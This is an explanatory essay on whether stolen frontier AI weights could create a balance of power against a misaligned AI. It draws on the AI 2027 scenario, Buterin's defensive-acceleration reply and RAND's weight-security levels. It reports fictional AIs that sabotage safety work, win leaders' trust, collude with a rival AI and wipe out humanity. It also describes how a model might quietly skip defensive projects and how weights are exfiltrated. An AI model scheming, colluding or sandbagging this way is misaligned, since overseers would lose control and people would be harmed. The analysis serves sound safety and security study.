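# Stolen AI Weights and the Balance of Power in AI Takeover Scenarios

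## The argument for several balanced AIs, and the scenario it answers

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold nearly everything that separates a capable system from an untrained one. They are stored in computer files, so a spy or an intruder can copy them, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, Chinese intelligence steals the leading American model, and in one of the two endings a hostile AI later kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that year that people could survive a hostile AI if others had AI nearly as strong and used it for defence. He did not propose theft as a way to get there, but if safety depends on having several AIs of comparable strength, a theft that gives a second power a frontier model might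 seem to help.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Engineers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They choose an architecture, a layout of simple arithmetic operations, and fill it with numbers that start out random. During training, software runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output. By the end, the numbers hold the model's grammar, chemistry and programming skill in a form that researchers can only partly decipher. The architecture takes up little code by comparison.

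Copying the file that holds a model's weights transfers most of the model's ability. In AI 2027, the fictional model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, two hundred times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4, yet its weights fit in a file of several terabytes. A thief who copies the file skips the training run. He can run as many copies of the model as his own chips allow, and he can retrain it, for example to remove its refusals to help with weapons.

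A thief who steals an AI's weights doesn't get compute (the chips and running time needed to train and run AI) or the original developer's staff, and may not get the recipe of data, code and tricks needed to build the next model. The stolen copy also dates from the day of the theft, while the original keeps improving. Still, AI 2027 roughly estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% with the stolen weights of Agent-1, which makes its developer's research on algorithms 50% faster.

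### AI 2027 and its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario AI 2027 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean and published it in April 2025. In it, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. Its Chinese rival DeepCent has less compute and falls behind, and in February 2027 Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and it deliberately works against them. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, but no proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, a joint committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. It builds a superintelligent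 successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's interests and wins the American government's trust. Agent-5 then makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and the two design a replacement for themselves, Consensus-1, which wipes out humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four against continuing to use Agent-4. The government merges the main American AI projects into OpenBrain, and researchers shut Agent-4 down and start again with models whose reasoning they can read. They eventually build a superintelligence that answers to the committee and makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, giving it a share of the resources in space.

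The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all the coding work of a top company's best engineer was 2030. Actual progress also lagged behind the scenario for a while. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

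Forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 article from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, mostly because of AI. On their reading, that puts the speed-up from AI five months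 ahead of the scenario. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate, since METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, the shift towards earlier dates matters for Buterin's case, because he says his arguments grow stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

### Buterin's reply

Buterin was writing about defence well before AI 2027. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen with his own programme, defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Matt Clifford, who co-founded a start-up incubator, describes the idea as "building better defensive technology", in a line that 80,000 Hours quoted when it interviewed Buterin. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* explained that the "d" also stands for "decentralized and democratic". The programme is therefore also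 political, as Buterin wants many people to hold the protective technology, with no central authority in charge of it.

Buterin published his response to the scenario in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted it in full on the forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage. Buterin expects advanced AI later than 2027 but grants the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, and he leaves aside whether a superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He objects that in the last part of the scenario, the leading AI acquires nearly godlike economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet even in the bad ending, the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if technology advances that fast, defences should improve too, so it is far from obvious that a superintelligence could easily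 kill everyone by disease, hacking or persuasion.

The reproduction number of an infection, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if countermeasures push the effective number below one. Buterin guesses that better indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately show people they are infected by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles. Constantly sequencing whatever is in the air would also expose a germ designed to spread quietly, the kind Consensus-1 uses.

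These factors are guesses, and they multiply only if each measure works just as well on what the others let through. They also apply to diseases that nobody designed. An AI that knew about the filters could look for a weapon that gets past them, or attack by several routes at once, as one commenter on LessWrong objected. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). But his case does not require a clean human victory. An AI that already holds a strong position in the world has much to lose, and a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. Kokotajlo can imagine a messy war instead of the scenario's single clean strike, but he still thinks the outlook for humanity would be grim.

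For countermeasures like these to save more than a small community of hobbyists, Buterin names three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run the world's physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack the defences of all the other countries, cities or security zones and disable them immediately.
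3. Consensus-1 does not control the world's flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of self-defence.

He thinks the first could go either way. In the next few years, governments might lazily hand all their security to a single contractor, or they might choose a mix of local and open-source systems. He argues at more length about the other two, which many pessimists regard as lost causes.

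Buterin concedes that, in the short run, a hacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find plenty of bugs. But if strong bug-finding agents are openly available, he argues, software developers can run them too and fix what they find before releasing the code. Over time that favours the defender, at least for the small, critical programs that keep people alive. He acknowledges that most security experts are less optimistic, but replies that if a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code, the scenario overrates superintelligence.

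To counter persuasion, he wants a less uniform media landscape and, above all, a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, is loyal to them and checks what they see and hear. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker analyser. He says such a tool is unlikely to reach everybody in time, but that equipping politicians, civil servants and some people inside companies might be enough. This defence addresses a stronger threat than the one in AI 2027, which explains in a note to its race ending that it deliberately left out mind-bending persuasion. Agent-5 gets its way through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well, among people who had already decided to trust it. An analyser could still help them if they thought they needed one.

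These proposals all reflect Buterin's preference for defence that would "armor the sheep" more than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting the wolves means finding and stopping every dangerous actor. People who think some future technology will let small groups destroy civilisation often conclude that only a hegemon with universal surveillance could do this. Buterin objects that, in a world without a hegemon, no state will accept another's surveillance of everything, and that a powerful AI could take over such a top-down apparatus and use it to attack. Filters, secure code and personal analysers armour the sheep. They make each target harder to hurt, whoever the attacker is, and they have no central control that an attacker could capture.

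Kokotajlo says this is perhaps the only item on Buterin's list of policy implications that he disagrees with. He too would prefer armour where there is a choice, but he thinks superintelligence is a problem like murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because body armour for everybody is not feasible. In his view, the strongest AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though it may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

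### Where the argument needs a second AI

Someone would have to build these defences within a few years, against an opponent far cleverer than any human engineer. Buterin briefly argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

That remark assumes that there is a second-strongest AI, that it is not far behind, and that it is working for us. The three preconditions depend on the same assumption. Local security forces stay independent of Consensus-1 only if they can get their AI from somewhere else. Defenders can find their own bugs only if the attacker does not control all the good bug-finders, and the personal analyser has to come from a developer other than the persuader's. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far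 ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up, and he concludes that the spread of technology becomes important as a way of keeping a balance of power. Such a balance is usually called multipolarity, meaning that several actors hold AI of comparable strength and none can dominate the rest.

The means he proposes are legal and mostly public. He warns against blanket hostility to open-weights models (models whose developers publish the weights), supports public AI initiatives, and thinks the American urge to race China makes things worse. He also wants superintelligence to come later, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he denies that speeding up frontier AI is good merely because someone does it openly. None of his proposals involves stolen weights. The idea that theft might serve the same end extends his argument, and it fits awkwardly because a stolen model spreads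 power to one more government, not to the many local actors he would like to see armed.

### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models carries risks. He also shares the worry about assuming that one AI hegemon is the only way forward, though the alternative he wants is international regulation of AI development. He accepts the reply's main technical claim, that a friendly rival AI with a company behind it could foil any particular attack, including a bioweapon, and could deploy the countermeasures fast enough.

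He doubts that the rival will exist. In his scenario, by 2028 the leading companies and their AIs have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors. Impressive new technology does appear, but nearly all of it is produced by OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs or their derivatives, which are working together towards their own goals. The wearable devices and air filters that Buterin expects would therefore come from the systems they are meant to defend against, as would the analyser meant to protect politicians from persuasion. DeepCent might have an AI capable of doing the analyser's job, but that AI is also misaligned, and he thinks American leaders would not, and should not, trust a Chinese analyser anyway.

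In the comments, Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, argued that people would notice if a supposedly brilliant AI kept failing to produce good defences. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for its fifty most promising ideas for defence, have human experts draw up their own fifty, and treat any glaring omission as a warning sign. They could also train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could draw up an excellent list of reforms to stop OpenAI from gathering too much power, and the company would not be carrying out most of them. Nobody would take that as proof of bad intent, because there is no consensus on what OpenAI ought to be doing. An AI could likewise fund plenty of showy defensive projects and skip the few that would get in its way. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, objected that a united OpenBrain would have far more leverage over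 its own AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be a different situation, since he had been picturing a few worried employees and a leadership that trusts Agent-5.

That concession narrows the dispute. Davidson's method has a chance if the people in charge distrust their AI and check its work. In the race ending they trust it, so the defences have to come from somebody else, and Buterin's case depends on the second AI.

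### Four tests for a route to multipolarity

Neither man offers a checklist. But one can turn Kokotajlo's objections round and read off what a second AI would have to be like for Buterin's defences to work. The following four tests are an interpretation of their exchange, and neither of them has endorsed it:

1. Closeness: the second actor's AI is near enough to the leader's that defences built with it hold up against the leader's attacks.
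2. Trust: the second actor has an AI of its own that will really do the defending, and people have good grounds to believe so.
3. Independence: whatever makes the leader's AI turn on people does not make the second AI do the same.
4. Time: defenders can put the protections in place before an attack, and before the leading AI can stop them.

Kokotajlo thinks a lag of six months is probably too long, and would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Calendar months can understate the gap. By September 2027 in the scenario, with Agent-4 at work, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and later models are faster still. Even at the September rate, a rival six months behind would trail by about 26 years of progress at the old pace, unless diminishing returns set in first, as the authors expect. Davidson still finds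 six months tolerable, because large-scale physical construction takes years for everyone, including the attacker. Both may be right, but about different weapons. An AI six months behind can still design a decent air filter, but it may be helpless against a new way of breaking into computers. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that if the explosion of progress lasts only a year or two, open models will be little better than the best AI of 2025 when the leaders pass the human level. Rival companies may do much better. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several firms were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines two competitors just one month behind OpenBrain. In that case, there will be close rivals even if nobody steals anything.

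Making an AI trustworthy makes it harder for a developer to stay close to the leader, because safety work takes time and reduces performance. Kokotajlo expects this "alignment tax" to set a careful company back by more than three months, and three months is the furthest behind he would allow it to be. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4, which could speed up AI research seventyfold, with a more transparent model that manages barely twentyfold, and it loses its lead over DeepCent as a result. A developer that has kept up by skipping the same safety work as the leader would be close enough, but its AI probably couldn't be trusted.

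Adding more developers helps least with independence. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out under Kokotajlo's post that hundreds of top AI companies would still train their models with similar methods on similar data. In a toy model where each of two AIs has a probability p of turning out misaligned and the two outcomes have correlation r, the chance that both are misaligned is p² + r·p(1 − p). With p at one half and no correlation, that chance is 25%, half the risk with a single AI. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 45%, only slightly below the 50% risk with one AI. Nobody knows the real values, but the correlation matters about as much as the number of AIs. Two misaligned AIs might also bargain with each other rather than fight, as they do in the story.

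In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. Two and a half years is long enough to install many air filters, but AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. Afterwards Agent-5 steers governments and much of the economy, and a defensive programme that threatened its plans would need its consent. A defender must therefore either start before December 2027 or have territory, factories and AI that Agent-5 does not run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubts that people would start early even if they could. He noted that after Covid-19 governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences against the next pandemic.

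## How the theft happens in AI 2027 and how likely such a theft is

In AI 2027, China steals a frontier model's weights in February 2027, ten months before people lose their last plausible chance of keeping control. A theft meant to supply Buterin's second AI would have to happen at least that early, because defenders need time to build anything with the stolen model. Whether a theft could happen that early depends on how well the leading developers guard their weights and how hard a state is prepared to try.

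### From the first plans to the theft

In AI 2027, China starts planning the theft in mid-2026. It has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from a mix of smuggled, older and Chinese-made chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. Chinese agents already regularly steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, the methods its researchers use to train better models. The weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. China's cyber force thinks it can get the file with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, knowing that OpenBrain may secure its weights before they act.

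In AI 2027, China waits before stealing OpenBrain's weights. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its research on algorithms, and it decides not to release the model. Only the team working on Agent-2, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen American officials are supposed to know everything it can do, but Chinese spies who have been in the company for years know as well. In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government. A cabinet member brings up nationalisation, but the President settles for stricter security requirements in OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

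In AI 2027, new security requirements come too late. China's leaders recognize how valuable Agent-2 is and order the theft of its weights. An insider with administrator access helps, whether willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. The file is about three terabytes, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. AI 2027 describes it as a smash and grab, which puts speed ahead of staying hidden. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The theft is clearly the work of a state, but China already has the weights.

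Russia tries to steal the model at about the same time but fails, because it started too late and had not spent the years needed to get people into the right places. Its spies do get algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no serious AI project that could use them. Russia's failure weakens the hope that theft would spread power, because a thief in the story needs a first-rate intelligence service, years of preparation and a large stock of chips, and only China has all three. America's allies get nothing. In May 2027, three months after China stole Agent-2, the British government still doesn't know what OpenBrain has built.

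The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. By May, officials are satisfied that the weights are safe. They are less confident about the algorithmic secrets, because many are simple enough to pass on in conversation and OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. One remaining spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the government starts wiretapping employees.

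### Five levels of security

*AI 2027* grades OpenBrain's defences on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Sella Nevo and five co-authors examined what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from attackers ranging from hobbyists to the best intelligence services. They interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six handled information security for the government, and the rest were security industry specialists, independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats.

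They concentrated on weights partly because weights are so expensive to produce (training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million) and partly because weights are comparatively easy to defend. An engineer can steal a model's architecture by memorising it, but he can't memorise several terabytes of numbers, and few people at a company need to read the whole file.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways in which an attacker could get closer to stealing the weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with equipment before it reaches the company, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. The paper also estimates, with the help of the experts, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. By these estimates, eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for criminals and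 lone insiders but feasible for states.

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A developer at the third level, SL3, can keep out attackers of the third class and anyone weaker.

| Level | Attackers the defences should withstand | Attackers' budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
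| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

The gap between the fourth and fifth classes is by far the largest. An operation in the fourth class involves about a hundred people, and the leading agencies run more than a hundred of them a year. An operation in the fifth class involves about a thousand people and uses methods years ahead of anything public. Even the most advanced states rarely attempt one.

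The experts gave similar answers about criminals and amateurs but disagreed most about states, especially about methods that go beyond ordinary hacking. RAND suspects that its scores understate the danger. Many of the national security experts interviewed reported that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known cases will be too low. The interviewees agreed that insiders are a serious threat, and the theft in AI 2027 depends on one.

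### How well OpenBrain guards its weights

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, applied the scale to OpenBrain year by year in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). He first defined the levels more precisely. A developer is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating the corresponding class of attacker when that attacker tries to steal the weights in under two months.

Even level 5, the top of the scale, leaves some risk. Suppose a developer only just reaches it, and top-level attackers make six separate attempts in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In practice they would not be independent, because a company that detects one attempt will be better prepared for the next, which is why the Chinese planners in the story expect only one chance.

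Dean put companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024. About a thousand employees could work with the weights as part of their daily research, which made insiders hard to guard against. He thought an older company like Google might be at level 3. He didn't expect much improvement in 2025, because open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were close to the frontier, so the leading companies had less of a lead to protect. In AI 2027, a lead becomes more valuable in 2026 as AI starts to speed up AI research, and OpenBrain reaches level 3 by December.

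On a finer version of his scale, OpenBrain stands at 3.3 in December 2026 and 3.8 in April 2027, so it is between the two when China steals the weights. Its defences should hold against an attacker with a million dollars, but China can spend up to a thousand times as much. OpenBrain reaches level 4 by August and level 5 only in December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives. So for almost the whole period in which the AIs overtake people, a determined state has a reasonable chance of breaking in.

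AI 2027 gives Agent-2's size as about 3 terabytes, whereas Dean's table in the supplement lists frontier weights at 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027. The difference hardly affects the theft in the scenario, because copying the file takes only minutes of the two hours. It matters more if the defenders have closed the fast connections and the thief has to take the file slowly. Moving 10 terabytes in two months requires a steady 2 megabytes per second or so, roughly what one household uses to stream a film in high resolution. That would be easy to miss in the normal traffic of a large datacentre.

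Dean rates the protection of algorithmic secrets separately from that of weights, and generally lower. He assumes that the most important insights from any given month fit into ten kilobytes of text, or a few pages, and counts the loss of more than one kilobyte as a failure. He estimates that stealing secrets requires moving about a million times less data than stealing weights, though his own example of one kilobyte against two terabytes gives a factor of two billion. By December 2026, some 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to a good part of these secrets, and he guesses that 20 of them are leaking to China. He got this number by taking the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project, about 0.5%, and doubling it as national security attention grows.

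Dean admits that these figures are guesses. The order in which things leak is more convincing. A rival will probably learn how OpenBrain trains its models long before it gets hold of one, and it will keep learning about OpenBrain's methods after the weights are secured.

### Why China steals only one model

Agent-3 and Agent-4 both exist before OpenBrain reaches level 5, so China could in principle steal them too. Whether it would was considered a toss-up when AI 2027 was written, but the scenario leaves out these thefts for two main reasons.

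OpenBrain can make a second theft much slower, without slowing its research much, by closing many of the fast internet connections out of its datacentres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, so a similar theft over the remaining connections would take more than three months. China could still get around this with a billion-dollar operation, but American intelligence agencies, by then on high alert, are confident that they would have advance warning.

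The other reason is that China has less to gain. For most of 2027 it is only two or three months behind, so a theft that takes several months to prepare and carry out might yield a model that DeepCent could already match. In August some Chinese officials suggest another attempt, perhaps by physically getting into a datacentre. No further theft follows in the story, and DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

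The first reason looks weaker than the second. Limits on outgoing data protect a model because it is large, and Dean expects models to shrink again as AI research makes them more efficient, from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 8 in August and 5 in December. Under the same limit, a file half as large takes half as long to steal. A thief might also manage without the whole file. Much of a new model's skill comes from post-training, which follows its initial training on large amounts of data. If post-training accounts for most of the difference between two models, a thief who already has one of them could try to copy the difference from the other's answers. One researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release later guessed that China would have stolen the post-training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights as well. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity by September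 2027, so the weights stay secure only if it keeps protecting them.

If AI 2027 is right, a theft would give China one model, and OpenBrain would then close the gap in its defences. China would have to choose its moment well, because it could not count on stealing another model each time OpenBrain moved ahead. If the sceptical commenter is right, theft could keep China near the frontier for longer, at least until the end of 2027.

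### What security specialists expected

Several of the assumptions in *Security Forecast* draw on polls at two workshops. Dean reports the raw numbers, and they are small. At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 people answered three questions:

- 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.
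- 17 agreed that no AI company would successfully put level 5 security in place of its own accord, without legal pressure and help from the American government. Five were neutral and five disagreed.
- 15 doubted that the government could bring a whole frontier AI project up to level 5 in less than six months, even if it made this its first defence priority and spent more than $100 billion. Six thought it could, and six were neutral.

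In the first result, 78% is the share of respondents who agreed that a theft is the most likely outcome, not their estimate of its probability. Someone who puts the chance at 55% and someone who puts it at 99% would both agree. Even if the 27 respondents were a random sample of specialists, the true share who agree could be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. But they were all attending a workshop on AI security, and people who attend one are probably more worried about the subject than colleagues who don't.

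A second group, of ten people, met online in January 2025 and put the chance that the US government would find out within a month about a theft in 2027 at 46.9%. If the government learned that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills, they estimated a 32.8% chance that it would intervene urgently and raise security to level 5 within six months. They put the chance that Stargate, a giant American datacentre project, or a cluster of similar size would reach level 5 before 2028 at 41.5%. They thought an American government project with 200 top researchers, selected to keep spies out, was about as likely as not to include at least one spy or coerced person. For a similar Chinese project, they put the chance at about 32%.

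Dean adjusted some of these numbers to fit the scenario more closely. He raised the 46.9% "slightly" and concluded that the American government finds out within four weeks. He also went from a 41.5% chance of level 5 before 2028 to forecasting that OpenBrain reaches it at the end of 2027. His reason for both changes was that AI progress and government involvement are faster in the scenario than the respondents may have had in mind. Still, the respondents thought that a theft might well go unnoticed for a month or more, whereas in AI 2027 an AI monitor spots it the same morning. If nobody noticed the theft, OpenBrain would have no reason to close its connections, and China could steal from it again.

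### The record up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. But by 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Anyone could download those models from the internet. A spy agency would presumably keep a stolen model to itself, so the leaks spread the technology more widely than a theft like the one in the scenario would.

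eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six AI firms based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The firms allegedly used distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. This copies part of the original's ability, while the weights stay on the owner's servers. The accusations make theft of the weights look more likely, because they suggest that there is strong demand in China for what the American models can do and that some firms will take it without permission. But a country that can get a good part of the benefit by distillation has less reason to risk its one chance at the weights.

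Two incidents in October 2026 give some idea of how well the leading companies protect themselves. The first was at OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on September 30 that someone had hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own models to trace the device, put a camera in the room, and reported the matter to the FBI, which arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. The criminal complaint gives no reason why he might have wanted the recordings. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

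Whoever planted the recorder could have used it to learn secrets but not to copy weights. Dean had expected secrets to be the easier target, and he suggested that even a fairly amateurish attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might succeed. The case fits that view, though OpenAI found the device within days of its installation.

In the other incident, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral broke into the internal systems of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They took less than twelve hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's coverage. The agents got in through third-party business software and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chat messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral, whose founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump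 administration's cost-cutting team, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but denied that the intruders had reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. It said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break directly into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also reported that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral considers the episode a warning that weak points in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the rules of the programme and failing to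 disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although every company struggles with this.

Most of what the public knows about the weights in both cases comes from the companies, which have an interest in reassuring people. But their accounts are plausible, and they match Dean's prediction that in late 2026 the protection of secrets would be about a level behind that of weights. He had also named workplace chat as a likely route for stealing secrets. Neither incident tested the weights against a serious attempt by a state. Cathedral is a small company that was working under the rules of a bounty programme, and the charge against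 the OpenAI engineer concerns eavesdropping.

The Anthropic case also raises a problem for the five levels. They sort attackers by money, staff and time, but AI agents let attackers do more with the same resources. Dean expects that by August 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs will manage hacking tasks that would take a team of 250 top professionals a full working day. A criminal group with similar AIs could attack more like a state, and level 3 security would then no longer keep a developer safe. Defenders can use the same AIs to find and repair their weaknesses, as Buterin hopes they will. Until they do, older estimates probably understate what each kind of attacker can steal.

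The absence of a confirmed theft is perhaps a little reassuring. The ten specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that the US government would take more than a month to learn of a theft, and a government that did learn of one might not tell the public. If someone thought, before looking at the news, that there was a 20% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model, and that half of such thefts would have come to light by now, hearing of none should lower that 20% to about 11%. The 20% is only an illustration, but with any reasonable starting figure, the lack of news is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. It is better evidence against a smash and grab like the one in AI 2027, which the victim would notice at once, than against a quiet theft by an agency that wanted to keep its access.

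## How far stolen weights close the gap

In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, which remains OpenBrain's best model for about a month. In March, OpenBrain's researchers use thousands of copies of Agent-2 to find better training methods and build Agent-3, which surpasses the excellent model China stole. A second AI can hold the first in check only if its capabilities stay close, so the value of the theft depends on what China can build from the stolen model.

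### What a thief still has to supply

A developer needs new training data, as well as compute, algorithms and staff, to keep building models at the frontier. In AI 2027, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves solving long tasks, on top of the data its own models produce. By March 2027, three huge datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights, so the model improves every day. China's stolen copy improves only if China does similar work with its own chips.

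Stolen weights can partly make up for a thief's lack of staff, training data and technical knowledge. A model that can do most of an engineer's job can serve as a workforce and write training data for its successor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, points out that weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

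Stolen weights do not replace compute. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, but its algorithms improve only about fifty times faster because the copies think of far more experiments than the company has chips to run. A thief with half as many chips can run about half as many experiments, however good the stolen model is.

DeepCent is roughly in that position. In August 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. China's share has fallen from about 12% in mid-2026, but DeepCent's has grown because the government has given it the use of almost all the country's AI chips, up from just under half. OpenBrain has less than a third of America's compute. That could change quickly, because the White House has a plan to seize the other companies' datacentres for OpenBrain,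 which would raise its share to 50%, five times DeepCent's. These shares are projections published in 2025, and the real ones may differ.

### How the gap moves after the theft

AI 2027 tracks the race with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. Suppose a company's researchers would need 30 days without AI to find a way to halve the cost of training a model. With a multiplier of 1.5 they would need 20 days, and with a multiplier of 10 they would need three. These times include waiting for experiments to finish.

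The multiplier leaves out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress and continues at its normal speed. With a multiplier of 10, total progress is therefore only about five times as fast as usual.

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, before the theft. In August 2027 it is two months behind, and in November three. Dean gives both companies' multipliers in his security forecast:

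| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio | Months since OpenBrain had DeepCent's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 8 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1.7 |

The ratio follows directly from Dean's figures. The last column also assumes that OpenBrain's multiplier grows at a steady percentage rate between the dates he gives.

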